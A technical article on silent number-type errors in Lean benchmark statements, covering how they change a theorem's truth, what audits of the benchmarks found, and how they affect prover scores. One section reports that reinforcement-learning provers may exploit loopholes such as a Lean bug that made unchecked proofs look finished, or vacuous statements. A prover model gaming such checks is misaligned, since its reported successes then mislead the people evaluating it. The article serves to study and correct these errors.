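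Lean also rejects an expression when its type lacks the required operation, and an available cast doesn't always prevent the error. If `n` and `k` are natural numbers, Lean rejects `-n = k` because ℕ has no negation. It doesn't cast them to the integers, where the equation would make sense. Similarly, the Lean Language Reference says that if a type has no numerals of its own, Lean rejects a `9` of that type even when there is a cast from ℕ.

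### Rejected and accepted errors

Each row of the table pairs an expression Lean rejects with a similar one it accepts. `n` and `k` are natural numbers, `i` is an integer, `x` is real, and `a` is a sequence of reals indexed by ℕ.

| Rejected | Reason | Accepted | Meaning of the accepted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a x` | an index must be natural | `a (1/2)` | `a 0` |
| `a i` | an index must be natural | `a (n - 1)` | `a 0` when n is 0 |
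| `Nat.choose x 2` | `Nat.choose` takes naturals | `Nat.choose (n / 2) 2` | n/2 is rounded down first |
| `Nat.Prime x` | `Nat.Prime` takes a natural | `Prime x` | always false |
| `-n = k` | ℕ has no negation | `0 - n = k` | k = 0 |
| `0.5 * n = k` | ℕ has no decimals | `1/2 * n = k` | k = 0 |
| `(2 : ℤ) ^ i` | ℤ has no powers with integer exponents | `(2 : ℤ) ^ i.toNat` | 1 when i is negative |

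The type checker rejects one half written as a decimal but accepts it written as a fraction, which evaluates to 0.

### What the author sees

When Lean rejects `a x`, the editor underlines the mistake and shows a message like this:

```
Application type mismatch: The argument
  x
has type
  ℝ
but is expected to have type
  ℕ
in the application
  a x
```

For a missing operation, the message begins with "failed to synthesize", followed by what Lean couldn't find, such as `Neg ℕ`, negation on the naturals. A third message involves dot notation, in which `n.choose 2` is short for `Nat.choose n 2`. If `x` is real, Lean looks for a function named `Real.choose` when it reads `x.choose 2`, and reports that there is none.

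When Lean accepts a faulty expression, there is no message. The author can still look at the goal, which Lean displays with its casts filled in. Osborn gave an example in which `n` is 5, `m` is 2 and `q` is the rational number 5/2. Lean accepts proofs of both of these lines:

```lean
n / m = q
n / m = m
```

The left-hand sides look identical, but Lean displays the first line as `↑n / ↑m = q`, where the arrows show that the division takes place in ℚ. The second line has no arrows, and its division drops the remainder, so 5/2 is 2.

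The division in a line without arrows could be floor division on naturals or ordinary division on reals, so the reader has to check the types of the variables. Kyle Miller pointed out in the same thread that hovering over the `/` in the editor shows its type.

### How removing a message can change the problem

A type mismatch message names two types, and changing either one may make it go away. Suppose everyone at a party shakes hands once with everyone else, and the number of handshakes is 9/2 times the number of guests. Then n(n − 1)/2 = 9n/2, so there are 10 guests. An author who expects trouble with the fraction might declare `n` as a real number:

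```lean
theorem handshakes (n : ℝ) (hn : 0 < n)
    (h : Nat.choose n 2 = 9 / 2 * n) : n = 10 := by sorry
```

Lean rejects `Nat.choose n 2` when `n` has type `ℝ`, because `Nat.choose` takes a natural number. Changing the type to `ℕ` removes the error, but 9/2 then becomes 4 because division on ℕ rounds down. The hypothesis now has the solution n = 9, which makes the theorem false. The correct repair is to change the type and also write `(Nat.choose n 2 : ℝ)`, so that the division takes place in ℝ.

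Wrapping an expression in a conversion can do as much damage. Take a sequence in which each term is 1 more than the one before. To avoid truncated subtraction, the author makes the index an integer:

```lean
(h : ∀ i : ℤ, a i = a (i - 1) + 1)
```

If `a` is a sequence indexed by ℕ and `i` is an integer, Lean rejects both indices in `a i = a (i - 1) + 1`. Applying `Int.toNat` to each index gives `a i.toNat = a (i - 1).toNat + 1`, which typechecks. But when `i` is 0, both indices are 0, and the hypothesis becomes `a 0 = a 0 + 1`, a contradiction. Declaring `i` as a natural number leads to the same contradiction, because 0 − 1 is 0 in ℕ. Writing `a (i + 1) = a i + 1` with `i` natural avoids the subtraction.

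The error message can also point to the wrong variable. In a 2020 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, Saif Ghobash wanted to state that for every real `x` there is a natural number `n` with `n > x`. Lean 3 processed the line from the left, treated the comparison as one between naturals, and reported an error because `x` was real. Declaring `x` as natural would have removed the error, but the theorem would then have meant only that there is no largest natural number. Patrick Massot instead wrote `(n : ℝ) > x`. Lean 4 accepts the original line because it checks both sides before choosing a type.

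A language model that revises its output until Lean accepts it gets the same messages, and any of these repairs would end its search.

### How other systems handle the same errors

Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are proof assistants, and Disco is a language for teaching discrete mathematics. The table shows what they and Lean do with two natural numbers.

| System | 7 divided by 2 | 2 minus 5 |
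|---|---|---|
| Lean | `7 / 2` is 3 | `2 - 5` is 0 |
| Isabelle | `7 / 2` is the real number 3.5, `7 div 2` is 3 | `2 - 5` is 0 |
| Rocq | `7 / 2` depends on the notation scope | `2 - 5` is 0 in the scope for naturals |
| Disco | `7 / 2` is the fraction 7/2, `7 // 2` is 3 | `2 - 5` is −3, `2 .- 5` is 0 |

#### Isabelle

*Numbers*, a section of Isabelle's official tutorial, describes `div` as whole-number division on the naturals and integers, and `/` as true division on the rationals, reals and complex numbers. If someone writes `/` between naturals, Isabelle can cast them to ℝ. Manfred Kerber reported on the Isabelle mailing list that `(1::nat)/0`, where `::nat` marks the 1 as natural, came out as the real number 0. The feature responsible, described in Isabelle's 2010 release notes, inserts casts from ℕ and ℤ to ℝ in files that include the real numbers.

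The developers later discussed using `/` for both kinds of division. Nipkow (2015), in *Infix syntax for division?*, agreed with Jasmin Blanchette and preferred to keep `div` as a warning sign. Blanchette gave the example of the formula n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6 for a sum of squares, arguing that someone who has to type `div 6` thinks twice and multiplies the other side by 6 instead.

Subtraction has no such warning sign, and it truncates on naturals in Isabelle as it does in Lean. Blanchette called minus "a nasty case" for automatic casts. In both systems, the operands have to be cast before the subtraction to prevent truncation.

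The separate symbols give users more to learn. According to Paulson (2024), *The mysteries and frustrations of numerical proofs*, Isabelle has three power operators: `^` for natural exponents, `powi` for integer exponents and `powr` for real ones. An expression like `x ^ (1/2)` should therefore fail to type-check, because the exponent has to be natural and `/` doesn't work on naturals.

Isabelle proves 2 + 2 = 4 automatically but not 2 · 3 = 6, because it leaves the number type open and assumes no laws of multiplication for it. Adding a type to one of the numbers fixes this. The open type is a nuisance for beginners, but it also keeps a bare numeral from silently becoming a natural number.

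#### Rocq

In Rocq, a symbol's meaning depends on the notation scope, a named set of notations that the user can open or close (Rocq manual, *syntax extensions*). For example, `/` means real division in the real-number library's `R_scope` and whole-number division in the scope for naturals.

An author can override the open scope with a marker. In Tej Chajed's course notes, `3` is an integer while `3%nat` is a natural number, and one marker can cover a whole expression. Chajed remarks that this requires "yet another concept". A reader also has to know which scope is open, and that may depend on a line much earlier in the file.

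Rocq can be stricter than Lean about casts. A course file from the University of Maryland builds the real numbers from scratch and shows that adding the naturals 4 and 5 with real addition gives a type error. After the file declares a cast from ℕ to ℝ, the same sum typechecks. Even with a cast available, the order of the terms can matter. In *Extending Hindley-Milner Type Inference with Coercive Subtyping*, Traytel, Berghofer and Nipkow describe a simple method that accepts a comparison of an integer with a natural number but rejects the same comparison in reverse. They report similar problems with the method in Coq, as Rocq was then called, and they designed Isabelle's method to analyze the whole expression before placing any cast.

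#### Disco

Brent Yorgey's *Subtracting natural numbers* describes a more radical choice in the language Disco, where the difference of two naturals is an integer. Disco therefore rejects the usual recursive definition of the factorial, in which the value at 0 is 1 and the value at any other `n` is `n` times the value at `n-1`, because the function takes a natural number and `n-1` is an integer. The definition would run correctly, since it subtracts only when `n` is at least 1. Yorgey calls this one of the biggest sources of trouble for students. They can write `n .- 1`, which truncates, or define the value at `n+1` in terms of the value at `n`, but many don't understand why they should.

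Yorgey considered giving `-` a different meaning on each type, as Lean does, but rejected the idea because of functions like f(n) = (−3) · (n − 5), where n is natural and the result is an integer. Here f(3) is 6 if the cast is inside the subtraction and 0 if it is outside, and Yorgey holds that a program's meaning shouldn't depend on where the casts go. Lean's operator tree gives 6, but a reader has to know the rule to predict that.

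Disco could also track which values a variable can take and allow `n-1` once it has ruled out 0. Yorgey points out that this would never cover every safe subtraction and would make the remaining errors harder to understand.

### Should Lean accept these expressions at all?

Experienced Lean users generally defend operations that return a value for every input, partly because many laws then need no conditions. For example, (x + y)/z = x/z + y/z holds even for z = 0 if division by zero gives 0 (Paulson, 2021, *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*).

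The alternatives also have drawbacks. When Boldt (2025), in *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions*, asked whether the convention was worth the risk, Jireh Loreaux suggested writing 1/(2/3 + 4/5) with `divp`, a Mathlib division that accepts only invertible divisors. Every denominator then needs evidence that it isn't 0, including the sum 2/3 + 4/5. PVS, another proof assistant, generates such conditions from theorem statements as well, and users have to prove them. This would catch a missing condition in a problem, but it requires extra proofs.

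In a thread named *37*, Buzzard (2020) proposed a special value, `junk`, which would result from dividing by zero and persist through any further calculation. Jason Rute replied that every function that might receive a quotient would then have to handle `junk` too. Some odd theorems would also remain, since `junk = junk` would make a = 0 a solution of 1/a = 1/(a + a).

The main argument for having subtraction of naturals return a natural comes from sequences. In *1-2=0?* (Zhai, 2024), a newcomer argued that subtracting two naturals should give an integer. Riccardo Brasca answered that if `u` is a sequence indexed by ℕ, he wants to write `u (2 - 1)`. Under Zhai's rule, Lean would reject this index, just as Disco rejects the factorial. Lean also couldn't reject only the subtractions with a negative result, because in a complicated expression it can't always determine which side is larger.

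These arguments are weaker for floor division. Wieser agrees with the convention for 1/0 but regards 1/2 = 0 as a habit inherited from the programming language C. Python dropped this habit and now writes whole-number division as `//`. Wieser would rather have mathematicians ask what `//` means than conclude that Lean is stupid, and Buzzard also wants different notation for floor division and truncated subtraction. Brasca objects that 4/2 should still be the natural number 2. Isabelle handles this case with `4 div 2`, so a separate symbol seems a small inconvenience for making the rounding visible.

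Newcomers mostly want an error or a warning, and Damiano Testa suggested an optional one for beginners. The usual reply is that the mistake will show up later, when a proof needs a lemma whose conditions don't hold. rzeta0 couldn't see where this would happen in a theorem that concluded `b = 4/3` for a natural number `b`. Yaël Dillies answered that it would happen when someone tried to prove `3 * b = 4`, and rzeta0 asked what would happen if nobody ever tried.

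Dillies advised proving extra theorems that test the statement. Mario Carneiro compared this to software testing and said that theorem statements need tests because Lean can't check them. Mathlib's developers write some of these tests. James Hanson gives the example of the Riemann zeta function, which is undefined at 1 on paper but has a value there in Lean. Mathlib contains a proof that this value isn't 0. If it had been 0, some natural-looking formal versions of the Riemann hypothesis would have been trivially false. Benchmark problems seldom come with such tests.

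## How do these errors change whether a problem is true?

A theorem can contain a wrong value and still be true. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that a formalization error can make a problem easier, harder or impossible to prove. Number-type errors have all three effects, and occasionally the answer happens to stay the same. The outcome is often predictable from the form of the statement.

### Four outcomes on ℕ

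Each of these problems is correct with real division. The last column shows what happens when every variable is a natural number and Lean rounds each quotient down.

| Problem | On ℕ |
|---|---|
| a/b + b/a ≥ 2 for positive a and b | false |
| if 1 > 1/a + 1/b + 1/c, then the sum is at most 41/42 | trivial |
| if x/2 + x/2 = 7, then x = 7 | the hypothesis has no solution |
| if x + 1/x = 5/2 and x > 1, then x = 2 | still true |

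On paper, the first inequality follows from (a − b)² ≥ 0. For a = 3 and b = 2, the sum is 3/2 + 2/3 = 13/6, but Lean computes 1 + 0 = 1. The formal version holds only when the two numbers are equal or one is at least twice the other. Testing it with 1 and 2, or with 3 and 3, therefore won't reveal the error.

Proving the 41/42 bound takes some work on paper. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 is 41/42, and the solver has to show that no sum of three such reciprocals lies strictly between 41/42 and 1. On ℕ, the hypothesis is that a natural number is less than 1, so the sum is 0. Division on ℕ also rounds 41/42 down to 0, so the conclusion is 0 ≤ 0. The same proof would work with 1/100 in place of 41/42, although that claim is false on paper. A proof of the formal version is therefore no evidence that 41/42 is the right bound.

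In the third problem, x/2 + x/2 is twice a natural number, so it is even and can't equal 7. Any conclusion follows from an impossible hypothesis, including a wrong one:

```lean
theorem halves (x : ℕ) (h : x / 2 + x / 2 = 7) :
    x = 100 := by omega
```

Here `omega`, a Lean tactic for whole-number arithmetic, derives a contradiction from `h`. The same proof works with the correct conclusion, `x = 7`, but does not depend on 7 being the answer.

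On paper, the equation in the last problem, x + 1/x = 5/2, leads to a quadratic with solutions 2 and 1/2, and the condition x > 1 excludes 1/2. On ℕ, division rounds down, so 5/2 is 2 and 1/x is 0 for every x above 1, and the equation becomes x + 0 = 2. The answer is still 2 because rounding removes exactly 1/2 from each side at x = 2, but the problem no longer requires solving a quadratic.

Changing a sign can make such a problem vacuous. The equation x − 1/x = 3/2 with x > 1 also has the solution 2 over the reals. On ℕ, where division rounds down, it becomes x = 1, which contradicts x > 1, so no x satisfies the hypotheses.

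### Upper and lower bounds

An error's effect on an inequality depends on whether it raises or lowers the value. Floor division by a positive number never gives more than the exact quotient, and truncated subtraction never gives less than the exact difference. The next table applies this to two expressions that equal `a` in exact arithmetic, with `b` positive.

| Claim | On ℕ |
|---|---|
| `a / b * b ≤ a` | true |
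| `a / b * b ≥ a` | false for 7 and 2, where the left side is 6 |
| `a - b + b ≤ a` | false for 2 and 5, where the left side is 5 |
| `a - b + b ≥ a` | true |

Suppose a problem claims that a quotient q is at most c, but Lean computes a smaller value q′.

1. Since q′ ≤ q, the intended claim q ≤ c implies q′ ≤ c. If the problem is correct, so is the formal version.
2. If the problem claims q ≥ c instead, the implication runs the other way. q′ ≥ c would imply q ≥ c, but q can reach c while q′ falls short of it.

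For a difference, Lean's value is too large instead of too small, which swaps the two cases. This gives a direction rule for terms in the conclusion of a theorem:

| Error | Claim that the term is at most c | Claim that the term is at least c |
|---|---|---|
| Floor division | easier | harder |
| Truncated subtraction | harder | easier |

A formal problem is "easier" here if its claim follows from the intended one, so it is true whenever the intended claim is true. Its proof can still be longer, because a prover may also have to deal with the rounding. A formal problem is "harder" if the intended claim follows from the formal one, so the formal claim may be false even when the intended claim is true.

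An error can make a claim harder to satisfy and still leave it true. On paper, a(10 − a) ≤ 25 holds for every natural number a, because (a − 5)² ≥ 0. With natural-number subtraction, 10 − a becomes 0 when a is above 10. This raises the left side from a negative number to 0, which is still at most 25.

Floor division is also harmless when the claim is only that a single quotient is at least some whole number. For example, rounding down the quotient of `a` by `b` doesn't change whether it is at least 3, because either way `b` must fit into `a` at least three times. Rounding can make the inequality a/b + b/a ≥ 2 false because it adds two quotients, each rounded down separately. For 3 and 2, the exact sum is 13/6, but floor division turns 3/2 into 1 and 2/3 into 0, so the sum becomes 1.

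### Hypotheses and negative terms

Loosening a hypothesis has the opposite effect from loosening the conclusion, because a theorem only has to hold where its hypotheses do. If an error lets more numbers satisfy a hypothesis, the theorem has to cover more cases and becomes harder to prove. If fewer numbers satisfy it, the theorem becomes easier to prove, and if none do, the theorem is vacuously true.

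A statement that is true for real numbers can become false when its variables are natural numbers. For real a and positive real b, if a/b ≤ 3, then a ≤ 3b. On ℕ, this fails for a = 7 and b = 2, because 7/2 rounds down to 3 but 7 is greater than 6. Similarly, for real a and b, if a − b ≥ 0, then a ≥ b. On ℕ, a − b is defined as 0 when b is larger than a, so every pair satisfies the hypothesis, and the statement would imply that any natural number is at least as large as any other.

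The rule also reverses when a larger value of the term makes the whole expression smaller. If a/b is too low, 5 − a/b is too high. Dividing by the term or multiplying it by a negative number has the same effect. Two reversals cancel, so the rule ends up reversed only when the number of reversals is odd.

Rounding down a positive denominator makes a positive fraction too large, unless the denominator becomes 0. Suppose a real expression contains `1 / ↑(a / b)`, where the inner division is on ℕ. With a = 3 and b = 2, Lean gives 1 instead of 2/3. With a = 1 and b = 2, the inner quotient rounds down to 0, and since Lean defines 1/0 as 0, the result is 0 instead of 2, which is too small.

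#### A test on the prime number theorem project

In the lower bound that Tao reported as misformalized, n^(3/2) became n. This smaller power is in the denominator of a fraction that the lemma subtracts, so the fraction is too large and the whole bound is too low. The rule therefore predicts an easier lemma, which is what AlphaProof proved.

Tao's other misplaced divisions may include the fraction 4p₁p₂p₃/(q₁q₂q₃), which the lemma subtracts from 1 on the left-hand side. If Lean rounded this fraction down, the left-hand side would be too high, and the claim would again become easier, in this case trivial. An earlier lemma in Prime Number Theorem And ... shows that 4p₁p₂p₃ is smaller than q₁q₂q₃, so the fraction would round down to 0, and the claim would be only that 1 is at least 1 minus a positive number.

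### Smaller and larger domains

Changing a number type also changes which values a variable can take. If the operations keep their meaning, the effect depends on whether the statement must hold for every value or for at least one.

Shrinking the domain makes a "for all" claim easier to prove, because a claim about every integer includes the same claim about every natural number. For example, x² + x ≥ 0 is false for some real numbers, such as x = −1/2, which gives −1/4. It is true for all integers, because x and x + 1 never have opposite signs. On ℕ, it follows just from the fact that sums and products of natural numbers aren't negative. Ospanov and colleagues found miniF2F goals restricted to nonnegative reals, which are easier for the same reason.

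Shrinking the domain can make a true "there exists" claim false, because it can remove the only values that work. Wang and colleagues give the example of Bézout's theorem, which holds over ℤ but not over ℕ. For 3 and 5, the theorem says that some u and v satisfy 3u + 5v = 1. The integers u = 2 and v = −1 work, but no natural numbers do, because 3u + 5v is then either 0 or at least 3.

The domain rule, for quantifiers in the conclusion, is therefore:

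| Claim | Smaller domain | Larger domain |
|---|---|---|
| every x has the property | easier | harder |
| some x has the property | harder | easier |
| exactly one x has the property | either | either |

As with the direction rule, a hypothesis reverses the first two rows.

Shrinking the domain from ℤ to ℕ can make an "exactly one" claim either true or false, because the claim requires both that some number works and that every other number fails. Exactly one natural number has the square 4, but two integers do, so the change makes that claim true. Exactly one integer solves x + 5 = 2, but no natural number does, so the change makes that claim false.

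A "least" claim has two parts: the named number is in the domain and has the property, and no smaller number in the domain has it. For example, the claim that 0 is the least number whose square is at most 4 is false on ℤ, where −2 is smaller, but true on ℕ. Requiring the number to be positive makes the claim false again, because it excludes 0. If the named number stays in the domain and the property keeps its meaning, a true claim stays true when the domain shrinks, because shrinking can only remove other candidates.

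An "if and only if" statement becomes unpredictable when one of its sides contains a quantifier. That side is the conclusion of one implication and the hypothesis of the other, so a change of domain makes one implication easier and the other harder. For integers a and b, take the equation ax = b:

- if x must be an integer, the equation has a solution if and only if a divides b
- if x can be rational, it has a solution if and only if a ≠ 0 or b = 0

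Each statement becomes false if x has the other type. For example, when a = 2 and b = 3, the only solution is 3/2.

#### A test on CombiBench

The faulty CombiBench problem about periodic words assumed that no natural number below the minimal period N is a period, which mistakenly included 0. Because this "for all" claim covers too large a domain, the hypothesis is harder to satisfy and the theorem is easier to prove. The rule predicts this direction but not the size of the change, which in this case was large enough to make the hypotheses contradict each other.

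Wang and colleagues classify expanding a quantifier's domain as strengthening the claim. That is right for a "for all" in the conclusion, but in the CombiBench problem the expansion strengthened a hypothesis and so weakened the theorem.

A missing hypothesis makes a theorem harder to prove, and can make it false, because the theorem must then hold in more cases. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count missing hypotheses and missing positivity conditions as specification errors, which they write typically make a problem easier. That is true when a formalization drops part of the question. But their examples include another CombiBench problem, which asks for a proof that the midpoints between 997 points in the plane include at least 1991 different points. An early version didn't require the 997 points to be distinct. It was false, because 997 copies of the same point have only one midpoint.

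Omitting a positivity condition from a hypothesis can still make a problem easier, as happened with the minimal period and with the FormalMATH sequence whose defining equation included the case n = 0.

### When the rules give no answer

Neither rule is enough to determine how rounding a term affects an equation. An equation is both an upper and a lower bound, so by the direction rule, rounding makes one half easier and the other harder. The hypothesis x/2 + x/2 = 7 became impossible, while x + 1/x = 5/2 kept its solution, and these outcomes could only be found by calculation. The truncated subtraction in FormalMATH item 5164 was also inside an equation, in the description of a set.

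Knowing that a value is too high or too low doesn't help when a problem depends on divisibility, parity or primality, because increasing a number can make any of these properties true or false. The problem about 7^k − 3^n lost its solution because the value changed from −32, which divides 32, to 0, which doesn't.

The direction rule also applies only when the rest of the inequality stays fixed. In the 1/2 < n/9 item, Lean rounds down both sides. Lowering 1/2 can add numbers to the set, while lowering n/9 can remove them. The problem asks for the set's least member, which would be hard to predict even if only one side had changed.

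The 41/42 problem combines several of these effects. Rounding down the reciprocals makes the conclusion easier to satisfy, but rounding down 41/42 makes it harder. Rounding in the hypothesis also makes the theorem harder, because it admits triples such as a = b = c = 2, whose exact reciprocals add up to 3/2. The resulting theorem is trivial even though two of the three changes tend to make it harder, so counting the changes can't replace computing the values.

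Finally, the two rules can disagree, since a change of type may affect both the range and the operations. For example, changing ℤ to ℕ in the claim that x − 3 < x for every integer x shrinks the domain of a "for all" claim, which should make it easier to satisfy. But the change also truncates the subtraction, which should make an upper bound on a difference harder to satisfy. On ℕ, the claim is true for every positive number but false at 0, where it becomes 0 < 0.

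## How common are they, and what do they do to scores and training?

The closest thing to a count of number-type errors comes from a June 2026 audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, who ran automatic checkers over 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks. The checkers produced 4,833 warnings across 10,318 problems, including 796 about subtraction on ℕ and 538 about integer division. Of all the warnings, only 398 come with a machine-checked proof that something is wrong.

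| Benchmark | Problems | All warnings | Natural subtraction | Integer division | Proven defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMATH, full | 5,560 | 3,250 | 582 | 423 | 141 |
| FormalMATH, short selection | 425 | 213 | 34 | 25 | 6 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 7 | 6 | 208 |
| ProofNet, two versions | 742 | 149 | 14 | 7 | 6 |
| miniF2F, seven versions | 3,166 | 773 | 132 | 75 | 36 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 27 | 2 | 1 |
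| Total | 10,318 | 4,833 | 796 | 538 | 398 |

These totals count many problems more than once. The short FormalMATH selection is part of the full benchmark, and two of the miniF2F versions contain the same formal statements, split differently into training and test sets. Counting only one full version of each benchmark leaves 6,844 problems and about 640 warnings about natural-number subtraction, most of them in FormalMATH.

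### Why the warnings are not an error rate

The subtraction checker finds each `a - b` on ℕ, tries to prove b ≤ a from the hypotheses, and reports a warning if it fails. The subtraction may truncate, or b ≤ a may hold but the checker's tactics can't prove it. For example, `b^2 + 5 - 4 * b`, the reordered formula that repairs FormalMATH item 5164, never truncates. But the tactics cover linear arithmetic and simplification, which are probably not enough to prove an inequality with a square. If so, the repaired statement would get the same warning as the faulty one.

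The division warnings are weaker evidence. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this check informational because not every use of integer division is a mistake. They also describe it as a check for division on ℤ. If that description is complete, the 538 warnings do not include division on ℕ, which caused the error in the 1/2 < n/9 problem.

A single statement can trigger several warnings, so counting warnings would not give the number of faulty problems even if every warning marked a genuine fault. The number of warnings can also rise when a benchmark improves. Ospanov and colleagues checked every statement by hand for their two corrected versions of miniF2F, which have 28 and 29 warnings about natural subtraction, compared with 19 in an early Lean 4 version from before many corrections. Counting warnings of all kinds, the corrected versions have 193 and 181, and the early version has 79.

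The checkers also miss some number-type errors. None of them tests for a real variable in a problem that needs an integer, so a hypothesis such as `Even x` with `x` real would pass without a warning.

The 398 proven defects are more certain, but half of them have nothing to do with number types. That half consists of 199 axioms in ProverBench, which are claims that a file adds to Lean without proof. A prover could cite such a claim. The other 199 include 79 counterexamples, found by trying small values such as the integers from −10 to 10, and statements with contradictory hypotheses. The audit doesn't record how many of these result from a wrong type or a misplaced cast. Some could have other causes, such as a missing hypothesis.

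The ProverBench figures are also inconsistent. The main table has 370 warnings, 7 of them about natural subtraction. An appendix, which describes how a language model filtered the warnings, starts from 427, with 89 about natural subtraction. Those 427 cover only three kinds of warning, which total 107 in the main table. After filtering, 52 subtraction warnings remain, still far more than 7. The paper also reports hand labels for 15 subtraction warnings from ProverBench, which would be impossible if there were only 7. The two tables probably come from different runs or versions of the checkers, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The number of subtraction warnings for this benchmark is therefore uncertain by a factor of more than ten.

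### One error in several categories

Researchers also sort faulty statements by the kind of mistake, but their classification schemes divide number-type errors among categories that also contain other mistakes. Adding up those categories therefore doesn't show how common number-type errors are.

*CriticLean* (Peng, Yao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes one such scheme, developed while training a model to judge formalizations. The table compares it with the schemes in the audit and in FormalRx, Wang and colleagues' system for diagnosing faulty formalizations.

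| Mistake | Audit | FormalRx | CriticLean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction truncates on ℕ | Lean encoding, domain mismatch or wrong specification | truncation error | not mentioned |
| Division rounds down | domain mismatch or definition mismatch | truncation error | type error |
| Variable has the wrong number type | domain mismatch | object type error or domain constraint error | variable usage error |
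| Positive integer can be 0 | domain mismatch or specification error | positivity constraint error | premise translation error |

The audit classifies these mistakes inconsistently. Its overview of faults puts truncated subtraction under Lean encoding, but its instructions for language-model judges put it under domain mismatch. Item 5164, where truncation reverses the relation between two sets, is listed under wrong specification. The main text gives the declaration `n : ℕ` without `0 < n` as an example of a wrong domain, while an appendix gives it as an example of a specification error. The domain category also includes mistakes unrelated to numbers, such as using a list where the problem needs a set.

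Wang and colleagues assign each error to exactly one of 28 categories, with rules for deciding between them. Changing ℤ to ℕ is an object type error if the theorem depends on something ℕ lacks, such as negative numbers. If the change only restricts a variable's range, it is a domain constraint error. Some mistakes could fit more than one category. In the quadratic t² − 12t + 180, the wrong type for `t` causes the truncated subtraction, so the mistake could be an object type error or a truncation error. Wang and colleagues checked 200 labels by hand and disagreed with only four, mostly in borderline cases such as those between object type and domain constraint errors.

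FormalRx gives counts for its error categories, based on 52,521 faulty statements. But Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, created these statements by inserting errors into correct ones. It was asked to produce a faulty version of each correct statement for every category that could apply. The counts therefore depend on where the model could insert each kind of error and don't measure how often people or autoformalizers make it.

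In CriticLean, type errors are among the most common problems in 2,000 incorrect formalizations that experts annotated. The category includes both the silent floor division of two naturals and type mismatches that Lean rejects. CriticLean notes that errors in this group typically prevent the code from compiling, so the count doesn't show how many type errors went unnoticed.

Dai, Yan and Lin (2026), in *The Signal-Coverage Matrix*, use "type" in yet another sense. Their type failures are statements that Lean rejects for any reason, including an unknown function name. Lean accepts a statement with a silent number-type error, so they would call the error a semantic failure rather than a type failure, along with dropped hypotheses and reversed inequalities.

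None of these studies reports the share of problems with a number-type error. The worked examples show that such errors occur in published benchmarks, and the warnings show that subtraction on ℕ is common enough to be worth checking. To measure the rate, someone would have to take a random sample of problems and record every wrong type and misplaced cast, even in statements with other errors.

### Defective items and prover scores

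Ammanamanchi and colleagues directly tested how repairs affect scores. They chose 20 problems with proven defects from four datasets, corrected them by hand, and gave the original and corrected versions to two modestly sized provers.

| Prover | Original statements solved | Corrected statements solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

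The two provers were bound to score zero on the original statements, which were unprovable. Correcting the statements gained each prover only two or three solutions, because most of the problems were still too hard. The defects would probably have lowered a stronger prover's score more. The paper doesn't list the causes of the 20 defects, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of number-type errors alone.

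The effect on a whole benchmark is smaller, because most items are not known to be false. The checkers found 55 counterexamples in the full FormalMATH benchmark. Even if each belongs to a different problem and a prover could solve every corrected version, repairing them would raise the prover's score by only one percentage point. The true effect could be larger, because the search covered only small values and some kinds of statement.

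Ospanov and colleagues repaired the 16 unprovable statements they had found in miniF2F, as part of a revision that changed more than 300 statements. They report that provers then solved some of the 16. Since those statements had various faults, this result doesn't isolate the effect of number-type errors either.

The old benchmark had 16 false statements among its 488 problems, so the highest possible score was 472, or 96.7%. This limit hardly matters for a prover that solves half the problems, but it would matter for one that solves nearly all of them. The revision may not have removed every false statement. The later audit reports three counterexamples in each of the two corrected versions, although Ospanov and colleagues describe all their corrected theorems as provable.

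Errors that make a problem easier raise scores instead. In a benchmark, AlphaProof's proof of Tao's flawed inequality would have counted as a success. Ospanov and colleagues found that when greatly simplified problems were restored to their intended difficulty, provers did much worse on them.

They also measured how much such simplifications can raise scores. An autoformalizer translated each informal problem, and a prover then tried to prove the translation. One scoring method counted every accepted proof, while the other, modelled on an olympiad, gave no credit for proving a greatly simplified problem. The table shows the results of their most successful pair of models, Kimina's autoformalizer and the prover Goedel-V2, on the test half of the benchmark.

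| Version of miniF2F | Every accepted proof counts | No credit for greatly simplified problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.5% | 49.2% |
| Corrected, solutions given | 74.2% | 69.7% |

On the original benchmark, 28 percentage points of the score came from proofs of problems that were much easier than the competition versions. The simplifications include wrong number types, omitted parts of the question, and added assumptions. The paper gives no separate figure for wrong types.

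Ammanamanchi and colleagues also saw scores fall on ProofNet when they replaced weakened statements with human-corrected ones from a later version, but they give no figures. They point out that the effects of false and weakened statements can partly cancel out in a benchmark's overall score. The score can therefore be about right even when many individual results are wrong, and two provers with the same score may have gained and lost on different faulty items.

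### What flawed statements might teach a prover

A prover trained by reinforcement learning is typically rewarded for each proof that Lean accepts. It cannot prove a false statement, so its attempts on one are wasted. If a statement has become trivial, the prover is rewarded for an argument that may have nothing to do with the original problem. If the hypotheses contradict each other, it is rewarded for finding the contradiction.

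These consequences follow from the reward, but none of the studies discussed here measures them. Measuring them would require training one prover on statements with number-type errors and another on corrected versions, then comparing the two on sound problems.

The closest evidence concerns a different fault, a bug in Lean before version 4.20.0 that could make a proof containing the tactic `apply?` look finished although the kernel had never checked it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that the bug affected at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and they expect provers trained with reinforcement learning to exploit any loophole that increases their reward. A vacuous statement offers a similar loophole, though its proof is valid.

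### What compiler feedback changes

Faulty training statements often come from autoformalizers. Lean's error messages are the easiest signal to use in training these models to avoid mistakes, but a number-type error that typechecks produces no message.

Dai and colleagues studied what happens when a model receives these messages while writing a statement. They gave the language model DeepSeek V4-Pro 186 textbook problems from the corrected ProofNet. In one condition, the model wrote each statement once. In another, it received Lean's error messages and could retry up to three times. A second model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged whether each result had the same meaning as a reference formalization. For code that didn't compile, it judged the meaning the statement would have had.

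| Result | One attempt | With Lean's error messages |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by Lean, right meaning | 95 | 131 |
| Accepted by Lean, wrong meaning | 16 | 10 |
| Rejected by Lean, right meaning | 61 | 41 |
| Rejected by Lean, wrong meaning | 14 | 4 |

The number of correct statements rose by 36. Most of this gain came from 23 statements that already had the right meaning but contained something Lean rejected. Silent errors fell from 16 to 10, a change too small to be statistically significant.

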